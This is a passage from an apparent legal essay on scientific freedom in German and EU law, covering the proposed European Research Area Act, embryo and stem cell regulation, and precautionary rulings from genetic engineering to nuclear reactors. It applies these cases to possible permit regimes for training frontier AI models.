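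The UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights deals with science more directly. In Article 15(3), states undertake to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". Article 15(1)(b) gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Under Article 4, a state may limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with their nature, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

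In 2020 the committee that monitors the covenant interpreted Article 15 in its General Comment No. 25. It accepted that states may act on serious risks before they are scientifically certain, but warned that such caution should not needlessly obstruct research. It also said that scientists may openly question the ethics of a project and withdraw if their conscience requires it, a freedom relevant to disputes inside AI companies.

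In Germany the Convention and the covenant both have the rank of an ordinary federal statute, so a court cannot strike down a later statute merely for conflicting with them. But the Constitutional Court uses the Convention to interpret the Basic Law. People who lose in the German courts can complain to the Strasbourg court, whose judgments bind Germany, or to the UN committee, whose findings are not binding. Neither treaty is likely to protect research more than Article 5(3) already does.

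### The proposed European Research Area Act

None of the EU provisions so far sets out in detail what freedom of research includes, but the European Research Area Act, now before the European Parliament and the Council, may do so. The European Commission proposed the act on 2 December 2026 and presented it as protecting scientific freedom within a "single market for knowledge", according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). It is a proposed regulation, as EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026) notes, so it would apply directly in every member state once adopted.

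The proposed ERA Act defines research freedom in substance. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, report that researchers would be free to formulate their own questions, develop their methods and draw conclusions that public authorities dislike. They could choose how and when to publish, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. This comes close to the list in the German ruling of 1973. Authorities could not make research questions depend on political or ideological approval, or punish researchers for lawful public statements about their work. Universities could not use their autonomy to undermine their academics' freedom, though managers could still close a line of research.

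EU law has no general definition of research that courts could apply to an AI laboratory. The 2016 directive on visas for foreign researchers defines research as systematic creative work to increase the stock of knowledge, but only for the directive's own purposes. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, therefore slightly overstates the gap when he writes that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions. He adds that a definition proposed for the EU's data protection law could become the reference point for other instruments.

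The proposal mainly addresses political pressure on scientists and would probably do little against safety rules. A permit that depends on whether a laboratory can contain a model is not ideological approval, though one that depends on whether officials consider the research question desirable comes much closer.

Researchers could invoke the regulation against a German law, because EU law takes precedence over national statutes. The German law might then also count as implementing EU law, in which case the Charter would apply. The regulation would offer weaker protection against the EU itself than Article 13 does, because a later regulation would have the same rank and could depart from it.

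The EU's power to pass such a law is open to question. In its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* of March 2026, the European Parliament asked for a separate proposal on research freedom with its own legal basis. In June, the Parliament's research service expected the Commission to rely on Articles 179 and 182 (EPRS, 2026). Those articles better suit a law that helps researchers move between countries than one that regulates how states treat scientists who stay at home. According to News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026), the Commission has stressed that member states remain responsible for their own research and education systems.

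### The same restriction from Berlin and from Brussels

Suppose a law forbids training runs above a certain size without a permit, whether or not anyone plans to sell the model. Applicants must show that they can keep the weights secure. A research group at a Munich university applies for a permit. It plans to publish its findings and delete the weights, but the authority rejects the application.

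If the German parliament passed the law, the group would go to a German administrative court and rely on Article 5(3) of the Basic Law. Parliament would have to justify the restriction by a constitutional value, and the protection of life and health would qualify. The group could also argue that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass the law. The Basic Law gives the federation power over economic law, which covers companies more clearly than universities, and Germany added an express power over genetic engineering only in 1994. If the court were convinced that the law is unconstitutional, it would have to refer it to the Constitutional Court. The group might also win if the AI Act leaves Germany no room for a stricter rule.

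If the EU passed the same text as a regulation, the group would start in the same German court but rely on Article 13 of the Charter. The German court could not declare the regulation invalid. If it had serious doubts about the regulation's validity, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, where the group would challenge the EU's competence. The group's best argument would probably be that Article 114 does not cover a model that nobody will ever sell.

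If that fails, the Court of Justice would apply Article 52(1). The Court often gives the EU legislature wide discretion on complex technical questions and intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. But it can be stricter. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store data on nearly all their customers' communications, reasoning that the legislature has less discretion when it seriously interferes with an important right. The group would have to persuade the Court that refusing a scientist a permit is also a serious interference. Germany's Constitutional Court could still intervene, but only if the EU had obviously exceeded its powers and the breach was significant for the balance of power between the EU and its members.

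An American AI company might prefer to be restricted by EU law rather than German law. The Charter has no general rule like the one that defeated the law firm Jones Day's complaint under the Basic Law, and in the search engine case the Constitutional Court weighed Google's freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. A Californian company could therefore probably invoke the Charter against the EU's permit rule, even though it could not invoke freedom of research or occupational freedom under the Basic Law against an identical German rule.

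## Embryo and stem cell research

Germany's strictest limits on research protect human embryos. Taking stem cells from an early embryo normally destroys it. If the constitution protects the embryo, this harm is part of the method, whereas harm to other people from a virus laboratory would be an accident. Defenders of the German ban therefore argue that the constitution does not allow a court to weigh the embryo against the research.

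### What the Embryo Protection Act forbids

The Embryo Protection Act took effect on 1 January 1991. The federation had no express power over reproductive medicine at the time, so parliament used its power over criminal law, and the act relies mainly on prison sentences and fines.

Germany's *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) restricts embryo research, though none of its provisions mentions research. In the Federal Law Gazette's English text, anyone who uses an embryo created outside the body "for a purpose other than its preservation" faces up to three years in prison or a fine. The same penalty applies to fertilising an egg for any purpose other than a pregnancy in the woman it came from. Scientists therefore cannot create embryos for research or experiment on those left over from fertility treatment. The maximum sentence rises to five years for cloning and for altering genes that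 a child would inherit, though scientists may alter an egg or sperm cell in a dish if it cannot be used for fertilisation.

The act counts a fertilised egg as an embryo from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. It also covers any totipotent cell taken from an embryo, meaning a cell that could still grow into a complete human being. Embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, meaning they can turn into heart, nerve or other tissue but not into an individual, so the act did not cover them. It was a crime to destroy an embryo in Germany to obtain stem cells, but legal to import stem cells from embryos destroyed abroad.

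To prevent leftover embryos, the act also forbids doctors to fertilise more eggs than they may transfer in one treatment cycle. Some embryos are still left over, for example because a couple decides to have no more children. According to *Ethical balancing of rights and interests*, a text by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, clinics froze around 20,000 embryos in 2019. Couples may donate leftover embryos to other couples or have them discarded, but may not donate them for research.

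### The argument from dignity

Supporters of the ban argue that an embryo has human dignity from fertilisation and that destroying it to gain knowledge violates that dignity. Because dignity is inviolable under Article 1 of the Basic Law, they conclude that no benefit can justify the violation and that research must give way.

The Basic Law does not specify when dignity begins, but the Constitutional Court came close to an answer in its two abortion rulings. In 1975 it held that all human life has dignity, and that human life exists from the fourteenth day after conception at the latest. In 1993 it confirmed that unborn life has dignity, but left open whether that life begins at fertilisation, because the abortion law under review applied only after implantation. Stem cell researchers are interested in embryos about five days old. Both rulings can therefore support the claim that these embryos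 have dignity, but neither establishes it.

Supporters of the claim point out that the embryo belongs to the human species and develops into a child without a sharp break. Critics reply that an embryo can still split into twins during its first two weeks, which makes it hard to say which individual has the dignity. They add that an embryo in a dish will not become anyone unless a doctor transfers it to a womb. Many of them favour protection that increases as the embryo develops.

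Defenders of the strict view can answer that every later starting point is also disputed, and that the state should err on the side of protection when a human being may be involved. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but if the ban rests on doubt about whether the embryo has dignity, it is harder to insist that no benefit of research could ever outweigh the embryo's protection.

German law also does not consistently treat early embryos as holders of full dignity. The criminal code does not count preventing implantation as abortion, and it leaves abortion in the first twelve weeks unpunished if the woman has had counselling. Since 2011 the Embryo Protection Act has allowed doctors to test embryos in the dish for a serious hereditary disease that is highly likely in the family, or for defects that would probably end in miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics committee must approve each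 case. Clinics do not have to transfer embryos that fail the test.

The usual reply is that pregnancy creates a conflict inside a woman's own body, and that scientists have no comparable claim. This explains the abortion rules fairly well but is less convincing for embryo testing, where doctors examine embryos that are not yet in anyone's body. Even there, the parents' interests are far more personal than a scientist's.

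The claim that research violates the embryo's dignity goes back to Kant's rule against treating a human being merely as a means. Starck applies this rule to stem cell research in *Embryonic Stem Cell Research according to German and European Law*, arguing that an embryo's own purpose is to develop and be born, but researchers "consume" it for outside purposes, as a source of knowledge, a raw material for therapy or an instrument for diagnosis.

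One objection is that a leftover embryo will never be born, so research leaves it no worse off if the only alternative is to discard it. The academy would also let the couple decide, after independent counselling.

Someone who accepts the strict view has a good answer to both points. Doctors may not perform a fatal experiment on a patient just because the patient is dying anyway, and parents cannot consent to such an experiment on their child. The objection therefore persuades mainly people who already doubt that a five-day-old embryo has the same status as a patient.

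The best established part of the argument is that dignity cannot be weighed against other interests. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state may not kill innocent passengers even to save people on the ground. The Leopoldina (2019) also accepts the principle, stating that practices which violate human dignity "are automatically excluded".

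Some lawyers have nonetheless tried to loosen the rule for life before birth. In 2003 Matthias Herdegen argued in a leading commentary on the Basic Law that the strength of the protection could vary with the stage of development. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former constitutional judge, replied in a newspaper article that dignity would then no longer be inviolable.

A court would also have to apply a balancing test if the embryo had a right to life but not dignity. Article 2(2) expressly permits statutes to limit the right to life, so the court would have to apply the full proportionality test. Defenders of the ban therefore need to show that the embryo also has dignity.

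If both claims fail, the ban is hard to justify, because an unreserved right cannot be limited just because most voters disapprove. Some lawyers take a middle position, that dignity is also a general value the state may protect before anyone exists who holds it as a right. The ban would then have a legitimate aim, but parliament would still have to show that it was proportionate. A ban on creating embryos for research would probably pass that test, but a ban on research with leftover embryos would be harder to defend, since it mostly changes why they are destroyed.

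### A ban that the Constitutional Court has never reviewed

Germany's Constitutional Court has never ruled on the ban on embryo research, although the act that contains it is more than thirty years old. Even *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law*, which defends strict limits, has to rely on a Swiss judgment. In that 1993 case, the Swiss Federal Court held that a ban on research that destroys embryos was valid under the Swiss constitution.

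German procedure helps explain why the Constitutional Court has not ruled on the ban. A complaint directly against a statute must reach the Court within a year of the statute taking effect. For this act, the deadline passed at the end of 1991, before anyone had obtained human embryonic stem cells. A scientist challenging the ban today must first go through the ordinary courts, for instance by suing for a declaration that a planned project is lawful. Few scientists have the money or patience for this, and those who want to work with embryos can move to Britain or Sweden. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag could bring the act before the Court at any time, but none has done so.

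### The Stem Cell Act

The gap for imported cells became a political issue in 2000, when Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied for public funding to work with embryonic stem cells from abroad. *German Stem Cell Act* (2010) lists three parliamentary motions from early 2002. One would have banned imports, another was fairly permissive, and the third, which the Bundestag chose, was a compromise that banned imports in principle but allowed exceptions for research. The Stem Cell Act took effect on 1 July 2002.

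Section 1 of the *Stammzellgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2002) names the state's duties to protect dignity and life and to guarantee freedom of research. *Research on Embryos and Human Dignity* (2012) notes that the two duties did not have equal rank, because the legislation secured freedom of research only as far as the duty to protect allowed.

The act relies mainly on a cutoff date. Researchers may import only cells that were obtained from an embryo before that date, and lawfully under the rules of the country of origin. An embryo destroyed before the date cannot have been destroyed to meet later German demand, so Parliament believed it could allow the research without making Germany responsible for the destruction. The embryo must also have been left over from fertility treatment and provided without payment.

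The original cutoff was 1 January 2002, a few months before the act took effect. By 2007, when the National Ethics Council examined the issue in *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes*, several scientific bodies had called for changes. In 2008 parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007. This gave researchers access to many newer cells, but it weakened the reason for the rule, because a cutoff removes the incentive to destroy more embryos only if suppliers believe it will not move.

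An applicant must also give scientific reasons why the project serves an important research aim, which can be basic research or work towards new medical procedures. The applicant must already have explored the question as far as possible with animal cells or animal experiments, and it must be likely that only embryonic stem cells can answer it. This last condition is the necessity test from constitutional law, but here the applicant has to meet it instead of the state.

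The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, decides on the licenses. It first asks for an opinion from an independent commission of nine experts, five from biology and medicine and four from ethics and theology. It must decide within two months of receiving the complete file and the opinion. If it departs from the commission's view, it must give written reasons. Working without a license is punishable by up to three years in prison.

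This procedure restricts research less than it appears to, for two reasons. The institute must grant the license if the applicant meets the conditions, so it cannot refuse a project because the government dislikes the topic. The commission examines only whether a project is ethically acceptable under the act's own criteria, so theologians on the panel who reject all embryo research cannot vote a project down on that ground. Review by an ethics commission without statutory criteria would expose scientists to its members' personal moral views.

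### Licenses, and the dispute over the cutoff

About a year after the act took effect, Stafford's *Stem cells trickle into Germany* reported only five approvals, which some observers took as a sign that leading scientists were taking their work abroad. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) counted 191 licenses by the end of 2023, of which 134 were still in force. Around 100 research groups at 52 institutions held at least one.

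By the end of 2025 the total had reached 212, according to the ethics commission's latest annual report, *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026). The commission gave opinions on eleven applications in 2025 and supported all of them. One came from a company in Hamburg that studies Huntington's disease, and another from the Technical University of Munich, which is testing insulin-producing cells in animals as a treatment for type 1 diabetes.

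A perfect approval rate probably means that researchers know the criteria by now and don't apply with projects that would fail, especially those that need newer cells, though it could also mean that the review is a formality. The number of licenses is therefore a poor measure of how much research the cutoff prevents.

The commission is critical of the act it helps to apply. It concedes that most projects manage well with old cells, and many use two lines from 1998 (a line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing). But in 2025 the cutoff stopped a German-Israeli project from using cells derived from a newer line. Scientists who started work with newer lines abroad cannot continue it in Germany. Newer lines are also often better suited to treating patients, because their makers followed the manufacturing standards for medicines.

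The commission also doubts that the cutoff saves any embryos. Laboratories abroad created hundreds of new lines after both German cutoff dates. Worldwide, scientists published 726 new lines between 2006 and 2010 but only 72 between 2021 and 2025. The commission attributes the fall to the supply of good existing lines, not to German law. In any case, a scientist in Germany who encouraged someone abroad to destroy an embryo would risk prosecution under the Embryo Protection Act.

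In constitutional terms, this is an argument that the cutoff is not suitable for achieving its aim. A court might not accept it, because Parliament has room to make predictions and the cutoff also has the symbolic purpose of keeping German science from benefiting from the recent destruction of embryos. But the 2002 prediction looked more plausible when stem cell research was new and demand was growing, and each year of data has weakened the case for the cutoff.

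German criminal law also affects work outside Germany. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported that German members of European stem cell projects stayed away from partner laboratories that used newer cell lines because they feared prosecution on their return. Parliament eased this problem in 2008 by limiting the Stem Cell Act to cells located in Germany, but it did not change the rules on embryos. The German federal government gives the example of a microscopy technique from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg. Researchers in Germany may not help colleagues apply it to human embryos, even in a country where the work is legal.

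The Stem Cell Act permits the use of embryonic stem cells for research, but not for making the treatments that the research produces. The Zentrale Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung calls this a contradiction that is no longer justifiable. The distinction has some constitutional logic, since research has stronger protection than manufacturing, which is covered only by occupational freedom. But patients also have a right to life and health, and it is hard to explain to them why Germany pays to develop a therapy that nobody may produce there.

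Germany has discussed reform for years without result. In 2021 the Leopoldina and the other German academies proposed allowing research on leftover early embryos for important aims, with a federal authority and an ethics committee checking each project. The proposal would also let scientists obtain new stem cells in Germany. Two members of the academies' working group, writing in Leopoldina (2021), added that the law should set fixed dates for review and reporting, so that parliament could respond to new developments such as embryo-like structures grown from stem cells.

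In May 2026 the main German science organisations, as the Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, sent a statement to the Bundestag and the research ministry. *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026) describes German limits on embryonic stem cell research as tighter than those in almost every other European country. The ethics commission had called for reform a month earlier. At that time the Stem Cell Act had last been amended in 2017, and that amendment mainly dealt with paperwork.

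### Patents and funding in EU law

The EU's members disagree too much to ban embryo research, but the EU has made it less profitable and declined to fund some of it.

The leading case on patents again involves Brüstle. In 1997 he applied for a German patent on nerve cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped to use against Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent. The EU's 1998 biotechnology directive bars patents on uses of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes", and the German courts asked the Court of Justice what this exclusion meant.

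In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (C-34/10), decided on 18 October 2011, the Court defined the embryo broadly, as any human egg from fertilisation onwards, and included unfertilised eggs that scientists had stimulated to develop like an embryo. The exclusion from patenting covered the use of embryos for scientific research if that research was the subject of a patent application. It also covered any invention that required destroying an embryo beforehand, even if the application did not mention embryos. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld Brüstle's patent in a narrower form, without cells whose production had destroyed embryos.

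The Court of Justice refined its definition of an embryo in *International Stem Cell* (C-364/13), decided on 18 December 2014. International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, had obtained stem cells from unfertilised eggs that it had activated chemically and electrically. Such eggs divide for a few days but, on current knowledge, cannot become a human being. The Court held that an egg of this kind is not an embryo if it lacks the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. The result depends on the state of science, so a new discovery could make such cells unpatentable.

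The Court stressed in *Brüstle* that it was ruling only on patents, not on whether scientists may do the research. Refusing a patent does not outlaw any experiment, and it leaves the method free for others to use, which may help university laboratories. Companies that need exclusive rights to recover the cost of clinical trials are worse off, and some may drop the work. But freedom of research does not include a right to a monopoly on the results, so a government can defend refusing a patent far more easily than banning the research.

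Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, does not fund human reproductive cloning, the creation of human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells, or most work aimed at making heritable changes to human genes. It can fund research with existing embryonic stem cells, except in countries that forbid the work. The Commission has pledged not to fund the step in which researchers destroy embryos to obtain cells, but scientists may still do that step with national or private money where it is legal.

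A citizens' initiative called One of Us collected more than 1.7 million signatures to end all EU funding of activities that destroy embryos. In 2014 the Commission declined to propose legislation to do this, and in 2019 the Court of Justice upheld its right to decline. Governments have wide discretion to fund research or withhold funding. In January 2026 the US National Institutes of Health paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines for federally funded research, as Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reports.

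Funding limits are milder than a ban only for researchers who have other money. A German professor who depends on public grants may be as unable to pursue an unfunded project as a forbidden one. A rich company can pay for the research itself, so funding limits do little to restrict fields where companies pay for most of the research.

### Parrillo v Italy

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a ban on embryo research on 27 August 2015. Adelina Parrillo and her partner had five embryos frozen at a clinic in Rome in 2002. He died in a bomb attack in Iraq the following year, and she decided not to have the embryos implanted. She wanted to donate them to stem cell research, but an Italian law of 2004 prohibited experiments on embryos and made them punishable by prison.

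The court found that the ban affected her private life under Article 8 of the Convention, because the embryos contained her genetic material and so were part of her identity. But it upheld the ban by sixteen votes to one. European countries had no common position on embryo research, and the question was morally delicate, so the court left Italy wide discretion. It also noted that there was no evidence of whether her late partner would have agreed to the donation. She had objected that Italian scientists could work with cells from embryos destroyed abroad, but the court did not think this made the ban unlawful.

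The court did not need to decide whether embryos have a right to life, and it did not do so. The judgment shows that a state can defend a research ban in Strasbourg on ethical grounds that other states reject. It is of limited use for establishing scientists' own rights, because the applicant was a donor and the court considered her right to private life. If a scientist brought a similar case, the court would probably allow the state the same discretion.

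### What carries over to AI research

The dignity argument does not apply to AI, because it concerns what researchers do to the object of their experiment. An AI model is not a human being, and Article 1 does not protect it. The people AI research might harm are third parties, like the neighbours of a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria. Researchers who train a risky model expose these people to danger, but do not use them as a means to obtain results.

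A German ban on AI research would therefore have to rest mainly on the right to life and health, and the state would have to justify it under the full proportionality test. Experiments that used people directly, such as one in which a model manipulated unsuspecting users, might be an exception.

If parliament banned the training of models with certain dangerous abilities but wanted scientists to study existing ones, it could again set a cutoff date and allow research on models whose weights existed before it. An authority could check the date without judging whether the research was worthwhile, and nobody would have a reason to train a new dangerous model for German laboratories.

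Germany's experience with stem cells suggests that a cutoff date for AI models would work badly. Demand from German scientists was too small to influence how many cell lines laboratories abroad produced, and demand from researchers would have even less influence on companies that train AI models for customers worldwide. A cutoff would also do more damage to AI research, because a safety study on a two-year-old model may reveal little about current ones, whereas cell lines from 1998 are still useful. If the law instead allowed research on any model older than one year, the studies would stay relevant, but developers would know that each new model would soon qualify.

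The conditions for a stem cell license are a more promising template for AI training licenses. The law could require applicants to test their question on small models first and explain why they need a large one to answer it. It could also protect researchers from arbitrary refusals by entitling them to a license once they meet the conditions, setting the authority a deadline, and binding a review panel to statutory criteria.

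The requirement of an important research aim is harder to transfer to AI. It makes sense for stem cells, where the benefit has to justify building on the destruction of an embryo. The danger of an AI experiment depends much more on how well the researchers contain the model than on how important their question is. The Stem Cell Act has no rules on containment because the cells endanger nobody outside the laboratory. AI lawmakers would have to look to genetic engineering and virus research for such rules.

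## Uncertain risks: what the state may do and what it must do

Lawmakers had to regulate genetic engineering before anyone knew how dangerous it was, and they are in a similar position with frontier AI. Two separate constitutional questions arise in such cases: how much evidence the state needs before it may restrict research, and when it must restrict research because the people at risk have a right to protection.

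In *Schranken der Forschungsfreiheit und staatliche Schutzpflichten*, a statement to the German Ethics Council, Würtenberger describes the space between these two limits as a corridor within which parliament is free to choose. Parliament leaves the corridor if it restricts research so much that it violates researchers' freedom, or so little that it fails to protect the people the research endangers. The German cases suggest that the corridor is wide, since parliament may act on little evidence and courts seldom order it to act.

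### Danger, risk and residual risk

Police law lets the authorities step in when there is a concrete danger, meaning that the known facts make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. If the seal on a freezer of plague samples breaks, an authority can close the room under its general powers. The required probability depends on how serious the harm would be, and a lower probability is enough where many lives are at risk.

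Precaution applies before anyone can show a concrete danger. For example, a statute may require biologists to test a new organism in a greenhouse before planting it outdoors, because nobody knows whether it would do any harm. An authority needs a specific statute of this kind to act so early. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after precaution, which citizens must accept because no technology is perfectly safe. A laboratory that withstands fires and burglars could still be hit by a meteorite, for instance.

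Würtenberger places all of these on a single scale of probability, which works well for plague samples. But often nobody can say where a new technology belongs on that scale. Bickenbach's *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens* uses a definition from the government's environmental advisers, under which a risk exists whenever harm is possible, even if people do not understand the causes well enough to estimate a probability.

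### Precaution without proof of harm

The leading German ruling on precaution in research concerns the Genetic Engineering Act (BVerfGE 128, 1). The government of Saxony-Anhalt had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down several rules from 2004 and 2008, including the public register of fields. Other rules went further. People who handled approved plants had to keep them from spreading, and a new liability rule made growers pay for contamination even if they had done everything right.

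Suppose a university tests an experimental maize not yet approved for sale, and the wind carries pollen into a neighbour's field. Under the Act's broad definitions, the neighbour's harvest counts as genetically modified, so it cannot legally be sold without authorisation. The neighbour can claim compensation, and traces at the limit of detection may be enough. If the pollen could have come from several fields and nobody can determine which, each grower may have to pay the full amount.

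As Bickenbach reports, Saxony-Anhalt argued that nobody could calculate this risk, or probably even insure against it, so the rule worked like a ban. Because plants approved for sale had already passed a safety review, Saxony-Anhalt saw no danger left for the rules to prevent. It also invoked a strict standard from 1958, when the Court struck down a limit on the number of pharmacies because the legislature's fears for public health lacked evidence. By that standard, the legislature would have had to show that serious dangers were demonstrable or highly likely.

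The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) rejected Saxony-Anhalt's challenge on every point. The Court accepted parliament's assumption that genetically modified organisms carry a "basic risk". While the science was unsettled, parliament's margin of assessment allowed it to make this assumption without empirical proof that the organisms were dangerous.

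The Federal Constitutional Court's English summary of the ruling, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), gives the main reasons. Genetic engineering changes the basic structures of life, and the consequences are hard or impossible to reverse. Modified material is also hard to contain once it is in the environment. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The Court concluded that a legislature has a "particular duty of care" if it does not know the long-term consequences. This lack of knowledge therefore strengthened the case for the restrictions, although the state must normally justify any interference with a fundamental right.

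The Court also considered how the liability rule affected research. In the researchers' favour, it cited its 1978 ruling on why science should be free. It added that research on the risks of modified plants helps to protect people and the environment, and that field trials are necessary before approval. But research can also be the most dangerous stage, because the harm a new organism does may still be unclear. The Court thought strict liability would make researchers consider risks early and choose their sites carefully.

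The case concerned conditions on research. A university could still run its trial if it obtained a permit and accepted the liability. The Court stressed that the Act generally permits genetic engineering and does not require precautions that are absolutely certain to work, since such a requirement could amount to a prohibition. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an unproven basic risk could justify a ban, where the loss of knowledge would weigh much more heavily. The same question arises with experiments on dangerous viruses.

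EU law also allows precaution without proof, but it more clearly requires some scientific basis. In 1998 the Council banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost (T-13/99, 2002). The EU's Court of First Instance held that the EU need not wait until a risk is certain, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one.

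### Whether precaution prolongs ignorance

Bickenbach's main objection to the genetic engineering ruling is that people learn about risks through experiments, so a law that makes experiments too expensive preserves the ignorance that justified the law. If researchers must prove that their plants are safe, the state has to let them do the experiments that could prove it. Bickenbach would therefore have capped their liability or had a fund pay the claims.

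This is a good argument against heavy burdens on safety research in particular. It has less force against rules that allow small, contained experiments and tighten as the scale grows. EU law on modified plants already used such steps, and the Court mentioned them with approval.

Bickenbach also finds the "basic risk" hard to classify. If it is a real risk with possibly irreversible consequences, the Act's strict approval rules should prohibit releasing the plants. If it is only a residual risk, citizens must accept it, and the extra duties have no basis. This argument seems less convincing, because a legislature can reasonably allow an activity whose risk it does not know and still require people to limit any damage and pay for it. Kluth (2012), in a book on the Act, also criticises the Court's reasoning.

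A legislature may turn out to be wrong about a basic risk. *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa* argues that comparison with conventional plants has scientifically discredited the idea that genetic engineering brings special risks. Critics of modified crops already struggled to defend that idea at a round table in Berlin that began in 1992. But the dispute continues. The law firm GGSC (2026), in an opinion on the website of an organic food association, argues that nobody has properly assessed the risks of plants made with newer genetic techniques. Precautionary laws therefore need a date or procedure for review, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

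### The duty to protect and the Kalkar reactor

Fundamental rights mainly protect people from the state. In its abortion ruling of 1975, the Constitutional Court held that the state must also protect life against private persons. This duty to protect follows from Article 2(2), and people whose lives are at risk can invoke it in court.

Claims that the state has violated its duty to protect life rarely succeed. In 1977 terrorists kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and demanded the release of imprisoned comrades. His family asked the Court to order the government to agree. The Court refused because the government had to be free to choose how to protect life. The kidnappers then killed Schleyer. Under the Court's settled case law, the state violates its duty only if it does nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall well short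 of the goal.

In a decision of 8 August 1978 about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Court explained how much safety the state owes its citizens (BVerfGE 49, 89). The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. A farmer who lived next to the site challenged the building permit. The higher administrative court in Münster doubted that the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was a sufficient basis for such a new technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

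The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament itself must make the basic decision for or against a technology with such far-reaching effects, and that parliament had done so. If new developments undermined that decision, parliament might have to review it. The Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution that was necessary in light of current science and technology. If engineers could not yet build a necessary safeguard, the authority had to refuse the permit.

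The Court rejected a duty to exclude every possible harm, reasoning that it would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out most uses of technology. It read the Act as allowing a permit only if serious damage appeared practically excluded. It treated any uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason as a residual risk that all citizens had to bear.

The Court gave no figure for this limit, so deciding what counts as residual risk requires a legal judgment about which doubts are still reasonable. The reactor at Kalkar was complete by 1985 but never went into operation.

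### The Kassel order of 1989

The higher administrative court of Hesse, in Kassel, drew a much more radical conclusion from the duty to protect. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. It had permits under the general law on industrial emissions, but Germany did not yet have a statute on genetic engineering. Residents sued, and on 6 November 1989 the court stopped the plant. It held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament had expressly permitted the technology.

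The court relied on the state's duty to protect life and health, and on the principle from Kalkar that parliament must make the basic decision about a dangerous technology. This reasoning has some appeal, because if a technology can do irreversible harm before parliament acts, a company that goes ahead with it makes that decision in parliament's place.

Critics objected that the order reversed a basic constitutional principle. People may do what no law forbids, and the state needs a statute before it can restrict them. Bickenbach describes this as the principle that individual freedom is initially unlimited, while state power is limited. The duty to protect obliges parliament to pass a law if necessary, but it does not allow a court to impose a ban in the meantime. On the Kassel court's reasoning, every new technology with unknown risks would be illegal until parliament passed a law permitting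 it.

Kalkar offers less support for the order than the Kassel court thought. The Atomic Energy Act already required a permit for reactors, so the Constitutional Court did not have to decide what applies when there is no statute. Other courts did not adopt the Kassel approach. The Bundestag passed the Genetic Engineering Act in 1990, but Hoechst did not start regular insulin production until 1998, about sixteen years after an American competitor began selling the same kind of insulin.

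A German court that followed the Kassel order today could halt an AI training run simply because no statute permitted it. The critics' view makes that very unlikely, but it also means that parliament has to act early, because the courts will not protect the public while parliament deliberates.

### Dangerous activities under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to find that a state did too little, but mainly where officials knew of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (Grand Chamber, 30 November 2004), the danger was a rubbish tip above a poor district of Istanbul. In May 1991 experts warned that methane in the tip could explode. The authorities took no effective action, and in April 1993 an explosion buried several houses and killed 39 people, including nine close relatives of the applicant. A Turkish court imposed suspended fines of about ten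 euros on two mayors.

The Strasbourg court found that Turkey had violated the right to life in Article 2 of the Convention. States must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, with rules on licensing, operation, safety and supervision that suit the risk. They must also inform the public and respond properly when people die. A state that knew of a serious danger in an AI laboratory and had no system for supervising it would have a weak defence under this ruling.

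The experts in Istanbul had identified a specific rubbish tip and a well-understood gas. The court went somewhat further in *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples. It held that scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected each applicant's health did not relieve Italy of its duty. But the general risk was well known there too, so neither judgment establishes what a state must do about a danger whose existence experts dispute.

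### The complaint against the particle collider

The German Constitutional Court faced that problem in 2010 (2 BvR 2502/08). CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, was about to raise the energy of its new Large Hadron Collider, a ring in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. According to one theory of gravity, such collisions could create tiny black holes. The complainant, a German citizen in Zurich, feared that these black holes might destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years.

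CERN is immune from national courts, so she sued Germany, one of its 20 member states at the time. She wanted the government to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older accelerators had already used. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused an interim order, and she turned to the Constitutional Court.

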